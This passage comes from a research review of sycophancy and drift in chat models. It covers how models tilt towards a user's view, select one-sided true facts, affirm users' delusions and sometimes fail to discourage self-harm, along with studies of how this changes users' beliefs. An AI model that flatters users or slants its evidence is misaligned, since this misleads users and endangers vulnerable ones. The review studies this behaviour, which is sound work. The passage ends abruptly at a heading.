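Without such evidence (E = 0), her belief returns to 50% if a is less than 1 and settles above or below 50% if a is greater than 1. If we leave out the random noise that Ghosh and colleagues include in the equation, she settles at about 83% confidence when a is 1.5 and about 90% when a is 2. To dislodge her from the false view, E has to exceed 0.33 when a is 1.5 and 0.90 when a is 2. Making the feedback a third stronger nearly triples the evidence needed to undo it. The equation is theoretical and its quantities have no measured values, so this shows only that a belief can be much harder to correct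 than it was to form.

A factual sycophant makes correction even harder. If the chatbot picks external evidence to match the team leader's belief, E changes sign and adds to the feedback. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking that the sources are authentic, but every source a factual sycophant cites will pass that check. She would learn more from the minutes of the steering meetings or the manager's own account.

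People also choose when to check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised to a user who doesn't know how reliable it is in her field. If users check answers at a constant rate, the company does best with answers exaggerated away from what the user already believes. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, every policy that is best for the company is sycophantic for some answers, even though the company isn't rewarded for agreement itself. A team leader who looked up the records only when the chatbot defended his manager would be checking in this way. So being able to check outside evidence doesn't necessarily protect users, and the way they check could even encourage the slant.

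### A chatbot that never pushes back

The simulated chatbot sometimes gives the user unwelcome facts, because even a chatbot that is always sycophantic but limited to facts has only unwelcome ones available 36% of the time when she voices the false view. But its replies never include a warning that she has heard only one side, or a question about what would change her mind. A remark like that could help more than another unwelcome fact, because a naive user would learn that the earlier facts were selected and deserved less weight.

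The simulation also keeps π fixed for all 100 rounds. Real models can become more or less agreeable as a conversation goes on, and some push back more when they have more context. With the simulation's other settings unchanged, lowering π from 0.5 to 0.4 would remove the tipping point. Raising it to 1 would lower the tipping point from 92% to 71%, so a user at 80% who had been drifting back towards the truth would start to move away from it.

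## Which explanation best fits the model's behaviour

Three explanations could explain the model's part in the drift: training for approval, self-conditioning, and the cooperative habit of accepting assumptions the user doesn't flag. They differ on what should reduce the drift. The table shows what a tester should find if each one is the main cause.

| Main cause | Where the tilt should appear | What should change it |
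|---|---|---|
| Training for approval | In the first reply after the user shows a view | The stage of training, with much more tilt after preference training than before it |
| Self-conditioning (the model's own earlier replies) | Mostly in later replies | Replacing the earlier replies with neutral ones, which should remove most of it |
| Unmarked assumptions | Wherever the user takes something for granted, including the first message | Having the model list or query the assumptions |

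If the first reply already leans towards what the user expects, either training or unmarked assumptions could explain it, but this would count against self-conditioning as the main cause. Most of the relevant experiments tested these predictions by counting wrong answers or endorsements of delusions, which are easier to see than a slanted selection of true facts.

### The tilt in the first reply

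A wrong opinion in the user's question can change the answer before the model has any earlier replies to build on. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced this effect inside several models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers measured the model's preference between the correct answer and the user's wrong one at each layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the user's opinion shifted this preference at around layer 19. The model's internal representations diverged most from their usual values later, at around layer 23.

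Wang and colleagues found that when the question included the user's opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer. This doesn't fit the word "overridden", which suggests that the model settles on the right answer and then abandons it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points out that this kind of evidence identifies a band of layers but not what the opinion does there. We therefore can't use it to determine whether the model has learned to seek approval or is just accepting what the user takes for granted.

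Comparing versions of a model from different stages of training is more informative. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this for three open models whose developers had released a version from every stage. It measured how often each version abandoned a correct answer when the user argued against it, sided with the user's opinion, or showed social sycophancy when giving advice. The results are averaged across the three models.

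| Behaviour | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Social sycophancy in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

The largest increase came from fine-tuning on example replies, before any preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The models' tendency to accept the user's framing was already strong after pretraining and changed little in most of them. Since Cheng and colleagues also found little sign that raters reward this tendency, it probably began before preference training.

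This doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. The three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Much of their fine-tuning data also came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the small models could have learned agreeableness by imitating them. Yang and colleagues also found that raters chose answers that were more sycophantic, by an internal measure, than the ones they rejected, although training on those choices had little effect.

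### Deferring and giving in

Earlier studies disagree about whether models are more sycophantic before or after preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In log-odds, they measured the lead, which is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one before the claim, and the push, which is how much the claim reduces that lead. The answer can switch to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

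As a made-up example, suppose that after pretraining, a model's original answer leads the alternative by 1, and a user's claim shifts the balance by 1.5, so the model changes its answer. After further training, the lead is 3 and the same claim shifts the balance by 2. The model now keeps its answer, even though the claim influences it more. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that the further training had made the model less sycophantic.

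With this method, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. After pretraining alone, models already deferred to a claim in the question, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. They rarely gave in to a bare objection ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right.") at that stage. Every version with further training gave in more often than its pretrained model, at every level of certainty.

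This seems to contradict the first row of the table, where models abandoned correct answers less often after fine-tuning. But the objections in that test escalated from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, and the models wrote free-form answers, which pretrained models often garble. The bare objection contains no argument, so it better tests whether a model yields just because someone disagrees.

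When the objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. Unless the objection itself destroys the model's confidence, this fits poorly with Shapira and colleagues' finding that preference training hardly changes high-confidence answers.

In the project review, the model adopts the team leader's suspicion, which is more like deferring to a claim in the question than giving in to an objection. If the comparison holds, the model could have favoured his view in its first replies even without preference training, though later training stages may well have strengthened the tendency.

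### Alone and in conversation

The first reply can't show whether the model's own words add to the drift later on. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, studied this with simulated users who had delusional beliefs. The models affirmed some of the users' claims in conversation but correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra presented them alone, so they evidently had the knowledge to object.

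Luthra then tried to correct the models during the conversation by telling them to be honest, telling them that their engagement had made the user more confident, or asking them to assess their own replies. Each approach made the models disagree explicitly, but once the user resumed the original line, they were affirming the claims again within a few turns.

Luthra suggests that a brief correction can't outweigh all the validating replies already in the context, but did not test this. Most of the interventions used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Presenting a claim alone also removes the model's earlier replies, the user's messages and any sign of what the user hopes to hear, all at once. The relapses came after the user returned to the claim, so renewed deference to the user could explain them just as well.

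In smaller tests, neither stating that the user was senior in their field nor removing the emotional content had a clear effect. The model was more critical with AI agents than with people, although there were only six agents. Training on human approval could explain that difference.

### Replacing the model's own words

The direct test of self-conditioning is to change the model's replies and leave the user's messages alone. Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", which improved the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the whole task in one message instead of in pieces improved scores by 0.137 to 0.224, depending on the model. On average, neutral replies therefore recovered only about a seventh of the loss from splitting the task. If self-conditioning were the main cause, they should have recovered most of it.

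Results varied widely around the average, from a gain of 0.223 in calling software functions to a loss of 0.133 in programming. Repeating "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of the original replies had nearly the same effect as writing it once, so a shorter context does not explain the gains. In 40 conversations chosen from those that had gone badly for one model, the model scored 0.358 higher with neutral replies than in a rerun with the original ones. Self-conditioning may therefore explain little of the average loss but still do serious damage in some conversations.

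Experiments with questions about videos gave similar results. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), deleting earlier replies improved accuracy in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, and wrong replies biased later answers. Again, the replies accounted for only part of the drop in accuracy compared with asking everything at once.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether a model recovers after a user has repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, using 14 combinations of seven models and two question sets. Having the user admit the mistake, instructing the model to disregard the pressure, and having the model check its own answer each restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14. Deleting the earlier conversation restored it in all 14. In a closer look at five of the worst cases, recovery improved as more of the pressure was deleted, but was complete only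 when none remained.

Text left in the context evidently matters more than a later instruction to ignore it. But deleting that text removes both the user's insistence and the model's replies, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the lasting effect.

Self-conditioning should also protect a model whose earlier reply was right, but the evidence for this varies by model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about images that each could answer correctly. The user asserted a wrong answer either with the question or after the model had replied. Grok 4.2 adopted the wrong answer 37% of the time when the user asserted it with the question, and 11% when the user asserted it after the reply. The rate instead rose from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 17% to 24% for Gemini 3 Flash. The other two models changed by about five points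 or less.

These models reason in writing before they answer, so the researchers could also look for the point where the reasoning began to shift. On clock-reading questions, the shift usually began when the model changed its description of the image. On questions about stereotypes, it usually began when the model adopted the user's belief, and on pathology images it began in both ways. These findings are tentative because the automated judges agreed less about where the shift began than about whether it had occurred.

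Islam and colleagues also tested cases where a model had yielded to every kind of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, left the user's wrong claim in place, and asked only for the final answer. The answer became correct again on 79.2% of the mathematical problems and 31.4% of the pathology questions.

A mathematical answer follows from a chain of steps, so restoring the steps largely restores the answer. The answer to a pathology question is a yes or no about an image, so the user's claim can more easily decide it. Judging a manager's motive seems closer to answering a pathology question. If so, an even-handed analysis earlier in the conversation might not be enough to keep the team leader's final summary balanced.

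### Bringing the assumption into the open

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the prediction about unmarked assumptions. They simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and 30 invented users in increasing distress. Each user appeared in two versions, one with a delusion and one without. In the final stage, when users mentioned harming themselves or others, models that had to rate the user's distress recognised it in 88% to 99% of delusional cases and 94% to 100% of non-delusional cases.

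Some models nevertheless failed to act on what they had detected. OLMo 3, a small open model, directed users to professional or other support in 37% of its final-stage replies when there was no delusion, but in only 8% when there was one.

Accepting the user's premise seemed to matter more here than sympathy did. Long runs of replies that accepted it correlated with fewer offers of support in delusional conversations (−0.44) but slightly more in the others (+0.26). Emotional validation correlated with fewer offers in both. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that every unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to intervene later. Their evidence fits the assumptions view. It also fits self-conditioning, because each acceptance stays in the context.

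They then had the four weaker models assess whether the user held delusional beliefs before replying. The assessment alone did not significantly reduce how often the models confirmed the delusion, but it did when the models also wrote themselves a recommendation for how to reply. When the models summarised the conversation first, they were less likely to offer support, and they appeared to confirm the delusion more often, perhaps because the summary repeated it.

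If failing to mark the assumption were the main cause, identifying it should have been enough, and it wasn't. But the models were often bad at identifying it. OLMo missed 80% of the messages that contained a delusion, while a small Llama model wrongly flagged 62% of those that didn't. A suspicion about a manager is far more plausible than a delusion, so a model might overlook it even more easily. But asking a model what the user has not established is simpler than asking whether the user is deluded, and could work better.

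The clearest differences in this study were between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% to 61% for the other four. 404 Media reports on similar research in which the safest models became more cautious as delusional conversations went on. If the same kind of conversation makes one model more compliant and another more cautious, the build-up of context alone can't determine which way a model drifts. Differences in training are the most likely reason, though not necessarily differences in preference training.

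### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Researchers have used single replies and short exchanges to test the prediction about training, and tasks with right answers to test the prediction about neutral replies. None of these experiments tested either prediction on accounts that are accurate but slanted.

A tester could apply the paired-framing test to the project review by writing all the user's messages in advance, in one version where the user suspects the manager and another where the user suspects the supplier. The tester would then replace the model's earlier replies, have the model list what the user suspects but has not established, or do both, and measure how much each option shrinks the unwarranted difference between the two final replies. The results, in log-odds, might look like these invented numbers.

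| Earlier replies | Unwarranted difference, assumptions unlisted | Unwarranted difference, assumptions listed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Here neutral replies remove 1.0 of the 1.6 and listing the assumptions removes 0.4, so self-conditioning would be the main cause. Doing both removes 1.3 rather than 1.4, because the two causes overlap slightly. Running the same test on a version of the model from before preference training would show how much that training adds. If the earlier version also started at about 1.6, preference training would add very little. The tester would have to repeat every conversation several times, including the unedited ones, because reruns can differ by chance.

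If the tester writes the user's messages in advance, the test can't measure how the model influences which facts the user brings up. For example, if the tester replaced the model's first question about the manager with a neutral reply, the user's next message would still include the missed meetings. To measure this influence, the tester would need real users, who could answer a different question with different facts.

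## Whether drift keeps growing, levels off or reverses

The project review lasted six rounds, but people can discuss the same matter with a chat model for weeks. Researchers have variously found that drift keeps growing over a long conversation, that it levels off, and that the model becomes more careful instead. The outcome can depend on how much of the tilt in one reply carries over to the next.

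Suppose every round adds 0.1, in log-odds, to a model's unwarranted tilt towards the user's view. If all the earlier tilt carries over, the total grows by 0.1 per round for as long as the conversation lasts. If only 90% carries over, the total approaches 1.0, because at that level the tenth that fades each round equals the amount the round adds. (These numbers are invented.)

| Rounds | Total tilt if all of it carries over | Total tilt if 90% carries over |
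|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 0.99 |

After 40 rounds, a model that should have stayed at 50% would be at 98% in the first case and 73% in the second. After five rounds the two cases look nearly the same, so it is hard to tell growth from levelling off with a short test. Drift reverses only if later rounds reduce the tilt, for example because the model begins to treat the conversation itself as a reason for caution.

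### Growth over hundreds of messages

Some of the longest test conversations come from the chat logs of 18 people who suffered delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from these logs and replayed them to other models. At each user message, the tested model read the conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which GPT-5.1 scored for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The new reply was not added to the conversation, so the next test continued from the original chatbot's reply.

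For GPT-5.4, the researchers also added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 extra messages. Behaviours the researchers class as delusional rose by about 4 percentage points per 100 added messages, and claims of love, friendship or a unique bond with the user rose by about 6. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

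The estimates per 100 messages account for how often earlier replies showed the same behaviour, so repetition alone doesn't explain the whole rise. Moore and colleagues also varied how much of the conversation the model could read before the same user message, which avoids a problem with comparing long chats to short ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that declarations of romance and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but those messages may have kept people talking.

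The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the 30.0% covers every stretch in the self-harm test, while the 41.1% covers only those with 350 messages before them, which may have been harder cases. The 4 points per 100 messages comes from fitting a straight line, so it can't show whether the growth slows down.

The sycophancy result is the most relevant to a calm matter like the project review, and it shows no sign of growth. Sycophancy here includes praise, summaries that reflect back what the user has written, and dismissing evidence against the user's view. GPT-5.4 dismissed such evidence in only 0.2% of replies, even in parts of conversations chosen because the original chatbot had dismissed it. But a summary that put the manager's actions first and the supplier second would probably not count as dismissing evidence.

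### Five rounds of argument

Models can also move towards a user's opinion within a few rounds on subjects unrelated to delusion. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, such as the death penalty, a wealth tax and the safety of vaccines. Claude Opus 4.6 played users who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or were undecided. In half the conversations the user kept asking for the model's opinion, and in the other half the user argued without asking for it. After five rounds, the median model mirrored the user on 50% of topics when the user asked for an opinion and on 79% when the user argued.

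The researchers also had a judge model label every reply in 300 of the conversations. The share of replies on the user's side rose between the first round and the fifth, from 22% to 71% with users who held an opinion and asked for the model's, and from 41% to 78% with users who argued.

Part of the first rise comes from models giving up neutrality, not from drift towards the user. A model with a fixed position on every topic would still side with about half of these users, because the users argued for both sides. When undecided users asked for an opinion, models took a position in 96% of conversations by the fourth round. Giving up neutrality alone could therefore bring the share siding with the user to almost 50%, and mirroring has to explain the rest. In the debates, the models rarely took a position with undecided users at first (8%), so the 41% in the first round looks like genuine mirroring.

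These users stated their view at the start, so training for approval should, on its own, have produced most of the tilt toward that view in the first reply. In the debates, about half of the eventual agreement appeared immediately. The simulated user had instructions to argue harder each round, so the later rise could reflect the stronger arguments, the model's own earlier concessions or both.

Models seem especially likely to shift on questions where they have not taken a position. On topics where a model was neutral with an undecided user, the strongest of three simulated users persuaded it 84% of the time and the weakest 77%. On topics where it already held a position, the figures were 71% and 59%.

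Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, found something similar with medical questions. They suggested one wrong answer after another to 17 models. On one set of exam questions, this lowered the rate at which models kept the right answer by 16 percentage points, compared with presenting all the options at once. When the right response was "none of the above", the drop was 32 points. A model that abandoned "none of the above" was about as likely to accept a wrong suggestion as a right one. The manager's motive is also a question the model should leave open, so it has no firm answer to set against the team leader's suspicion.

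Drift does not always grow, even under this kind of pressure. In the debates by Nogueira and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored the user on only 8% of topics. Kimi K2 mirrored users less often when they argued than when they asked for its opinion.

### Settling at a level

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. In one experiment, models rewrote a passage for eight rounds under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and a formal academic tone. From the second round on, the user made requests that conflicted with the rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. In each round, the researchers measured how much the tested model's next-token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation. They used KL divergence, which also appears in the formula for preference training.

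If D_t is the divergence in round t, their model of drift is

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t,

where g is the systematic change, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the systematic part, they fitted a straight line,

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t + noise.

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so −a/b was 20.4. From a divergence of 25, the next value would on average be about 18, and from 15 it would be about 23.

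These results are evidence against steady growth over eight rounds, but they don't prove that anything pulls the model back. If the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, with each round independent of the last, b would still be near −1. The fitted values without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43.

Dongre and colleagues also tried restating the original rules in rounds three and six. The estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the small Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for a larger one. In a second experiment, models played customers who were shopping or booking flights, and the researchers reminded them of the customer's goal. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and a judge model's ratings of how well they kept to their role and goal rose by 16% to 27%. In some cases the divergence climbed again after a reminder, much like the relapses Luthra observed after corrections,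 so a conversation can evidently level off while the model is still too agreeable.

These results are hard to apply to drift towards a user because they measure divergence from GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation as the tested model. If both models lean towards the user, the divergence between them may not change. In the stretches of conversation that Moore and colleagues chose for endorsements of delusions, GPT-4.1 endorsed a delusion in 32% of replies, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, which makes it a poor reference point for measuring this kind of drift.

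*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that drift levelled off in models' stated opinions but not in their choices in tasks. One model tried to persuade another about moral dilemmas and questions of safety. Before and after the persuasion, the second model chose between two opposing statements and carried out a task whose options implied a position. For example, picking a vegan restaurant would imply support for veganism.

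The researchers varied the length of conversations with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 from two to ten rounds. The models' stated opinions changed early and then steadied, while their choices in the tasks kept changing as the conversations got longer. When the persuader relied on factual information, GPT-5 changed its stated opinion on 73% of questions and its choice of action on 43%.

The measure may explain part of the levelling, because a choice between two statements can't show an opinion getting stronger once it has switched sides. Even so, the result suggests that asking the model what it thinks can miss drift. The team leader could get the same answer every time he asked whether the manager was to blame, while the drafts became more one-sided.

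Geng and colleagues also gave models extracts from political books, up to 80,000 tokens long. Longer extracts from conservative texts generally changed more opinions, while progressive texts changed them early or not at all. The models' views were mostly progressive to begin with, so they could shift further in the conservative direction.

In a smaller test, the researchers hid the sentences most closely related to each survey topic. Grok 4 still changed its position in 83% to 90% of cases after reading the conservative texts. The general slant of a text can apparently shift a model's opinion even without specific facts about the topic. But reading a book differs from having a conversation, in which the model writes half the text.

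### Models that become more careful

The best evidence for reversal comes from an experiment that gave every model the same history. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers then sent test messages to five models, with none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it as history. They used 12 messages with all three lengths of history and four more only with the full history. In one message, Lee proposes to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and on protective ones, such as directing Lee to outside help.

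GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 without the history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 without the history, and its score did not change significantly with it. GPT-5.2's risk score, however, fell from 0.33 to 0.04 with the first 50 turns, and its protective score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5's protective score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history.

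The two careful models used the history as evidence about Lee's condition. GPT-5.2 quoted his remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of, and treated it as a sign of over-reliance. Claude often stopped going along with the shared story, acknowledged that it had helped build it, and urged him to contact someone. In a few replies to the full history, though, Claude accepted part of the delusion to argue against acting on it.

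Each model answered each message once, so each average is based on only 12 replies, or 15 with the full history, where the raters also scored three of the four extra messages. Those three could have affected the full-history averages, but the significance tests used only the 12 shared messages. As a small check, the researchers generated five more replies in each of two cases and got largely consistent results. The raters did not know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history it had received, which could have influenced their scores.

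A larger difficulty is that the history became more alarming as it grew longer, so the extra care may be a response to signs of illness and not to length. A project review has no such signs to prompt the model to step back, and the failures may carry over to it more easily than the care does. Nicholls and colleagues observed that in the most insidious replies, the model took the delusion for granted and built on it without openly agreeing. Using the word "pattern" built on the team leader's suspicion in the same way. Jain and colleagues also found that, with everyday conversations as context, the direction and size of the change depended on the model.

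Newer models are not necessarily more resistant to drift. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, the rate of delusional behaviours rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4. The newest models they tested, which also included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were all available by May 2026, and developers have released others since. The relapses Luthra reported were in one of these later models, Claude Haiku 5.5, but they followed deliberate corrections and don't measure how drift changes over hundreds of messages. Because versions differ this much, results from the spring are weak evidence about the models available at the end of the year.

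### How test design shapes the result

Drift can grow in a simulated conversation because the simulated user was told to apply more pressure every round, and the effect of that pressure then can't be separated from the effect of the conversation's length. A real team leader might instead mention something in the manager's favour or change the subject. Simulated conversations also vary by chance. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with the same settings, the final verdicts matched 79% of the time. Agreement fell to about 73% when different models played the user.

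Replaying a fixed history removes these differences, but it also removes the feedback between person and model. A cautious model may have to respond to a conversation that it would never have helped to create.

Replays can also make a model look safer than it was in use. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies in *DelusionEval*, and 86% of the original replies in the relevant stretches showed delusional behaviours. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the same stretches, the rate fell to 50%. Some of this drop was predictable, because they had selected stretches where the behaviour was frequent. The replay also lacked any memory and hidden instructions that the original chatbot may have had.

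Model judges add another source of error. The scoring method in *DelusionEval* matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Four judge models all agreed on 70% of the opinion conversations that Nogueira and colleagues compared, and most disagreements were about replies on the border between neutral and leaning to one side. Subtle drift consists largely of such replies, so judges are probably least reliable on the replies that matter most for telling whether drift grows, levels off or reverses.

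Sometimes a trend comes from the way drift is measured. Guo and colleagues count a model as holding its answer in a given round only if it has held that answer in every round so far, so the count can never rise. If a model had a constant 10% chance of switching each round, 90% of its answers would survive one round, 81% two and 73% three, even though the model would be no easier to sway in the third round than in the first.

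An average can also hide a trend. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Princeton, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using both the ordinary chat interface and the API, the direct connection that developers and most researchers use. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the conversations. Some had nearly the same average level of a behaviour but developed very differently from turn to turn.

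The audit also found large differences between the chat interface and the API, so API tests may not reflect what ordinary users see. Results from the same API were completely reversed two months later. A finding that one model drifts and another resists may therefore hold only for the version and interface tested.

### What would settle it for ordinary conversation

A decisive test would need long conversations about everyday matters, such as a failed project or a quarrel between friends, in which the model writes all its own replies. The paired-framing test could measure the drift. One user would suspect the manager and another the supplier, and both would mention the same balanced facts over 40 rounds.

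At rounds 5, 10, 20 and 40, the tester would copy the conversation and ask the copy for a summary and a probability. The original would continue without these questions, so they could not influence its later replies. People who had all the facts would then check what each summary included, what it put first and which caveats it kept. The summaries are essential because Geng and colleagues found that stated opinions can level off while behaviour keeps changing.

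To separate the effect of length from that of content, the tester could run another version with fewer rounds about the project and more about unrelated matters, such as travel plans. This padding would increase the tilt about as much as further talk about the manager if the tilt depended on length alone, but would have little effect if it depended on content.

The tester would also have to report results for individual conversations, not only the average. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, users on either side of the 71% tipping point tended to move in opposite directions. If real conversations did the same, the average could stay level while some users got an increasingly skewed picture and others an increasingly accurate one.

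## Whether the model changes what people believe or only echoes them

A model's replies can drift towards a user's view without changing what the user believes. The team leader in the project review suspected his manager before he opened the chat, and he might have become certain without the chatbot. To know whether it affected him, we would have to know what he would have believed if it had replied differently, or if he had never asked.

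Researchers disagree about whether chatbots change or only echo the beliefs of people who became delusional while using them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes two accounts. The first, taken from Dohnány and colleagues, is a feedback loop in which person and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. Psychiatrists call a similar process between two people *folie à deux*.

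The second account, which Pierre and colleagues raise as a possibility, is that the chatbot has little or no effect and the delusion would have developed in much the same way without it. Technology has often supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. In 1919, for example, Viktor Tausk described patients who believed in an "influencing machine", with invisible wires running to the bed. Contradicting a delusion often fails to dispel it, so a chatbot that endorsed one may have done no more harm than a chatbot that argued against it.

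Researchers can test whether a model changes people's ordinary beliefs by giving them different replies and comparing what they believe afterwards. Testing this with delusions would be unethical, because researchers would have to try to cause them.

### A rule about three numbers

Batista and Griffiths proved that examples chosen to fit a user's hypothesis can make the user more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. They also tested this on 557 people, who each saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Before the second and third rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

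The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. The ordinary version had instructions to run the game but none about which sequences to give.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
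| However it liked (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers going up by two" and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. This sequence fits both the guess and the real rule, which allows any even numbers. With even numbers up to 100, in any order and with repeats, 125,000 sequences satisfy the real rule, and only 48 of them go up by two. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences its rule allows, it would be about 2,600 times as likely to pick 8-10-12 under the participant's guess as under the real rule. A participant who assumes a random choice is therefore right to become more confident. But a sequence that really was random would almost always contradict the guess and expose the mistake at once.

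Examples that contradicted the user's guess helped less than random ones, perhaps because they were still too regular. The researchers' example of a contradicting sequence is 2-8-14, which rules out steps of two but suggests steps of six. The difference in how often people found the rule with the contradicting and confirming chatbots could also be due to chance.

In a fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to validate participants enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about sequences. Of these participants, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. Flattery therefore doesn't seem to be what kept people from finding the rule.

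The large drop in confidence with random examples was mostly appropriate, since about 70% of those participants never found the rule. However, 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The missing ratings can't explain the drop, because the random group's average would still have fallen by about 32 points if every missing person had gained 100.

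This is good evidence that a chatbot can change what people believe by selecting true examples. But the typical participant spent only about five minutes on the task and had no reason to care about the answer. The chatbot was also the participants' only source of evidence, whereas the team leader had worked with his manager and had evidence the chatbot lacked.

### Quarrels and political opinions

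Cheng and colleagues studied agreeable advice in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in March 2026. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, people were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it, and more convinced that they had been right. Some had discussed a real conflict from their own lives. According to The Decoder, willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict fell by up to 28%, and the effect was much the same when the reply had a neutral tone or when people knew it came from an AI.

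One of the study's examples shows how such a reply can mislead without saying anything obviously false. Someone asked whether it was acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer explained that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The intention may well have been good, and bins would have been convenient, but the reply left out the fact most likely to change the person's mind.

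These experiments are evidence against the idea that chatbots only echo what people already believe. If replies had no effect, people who received different replies should have ended up with similar views. However, the experiments compared agreeable replies with less agreeable ones, so part of the difference may come from the less agreeable replies making people more willing to apologise. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, and an intention to apologise may fade before the next argument.

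Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also made people rate themselves more highly on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. The researchers traced the change in attitudes to a one-sided presentation of facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. If so, a chatbot that stopped validating users but still presented one-sided facts would be less enjoyable but just as misleading.

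The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought people with opposite leanings closer together, so slanted replies don't always push people apart. The effect presumably depends on how slanted the replies are and what the person would otherwise have heard.

People liked the misleading replies in both studies of sycophantic chatbots. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. People who can pick their own chatbot may therefore pick the one that distorts their judgement, a choice that an experiment with assigned chatbots would not capture.

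### What a restatement adds

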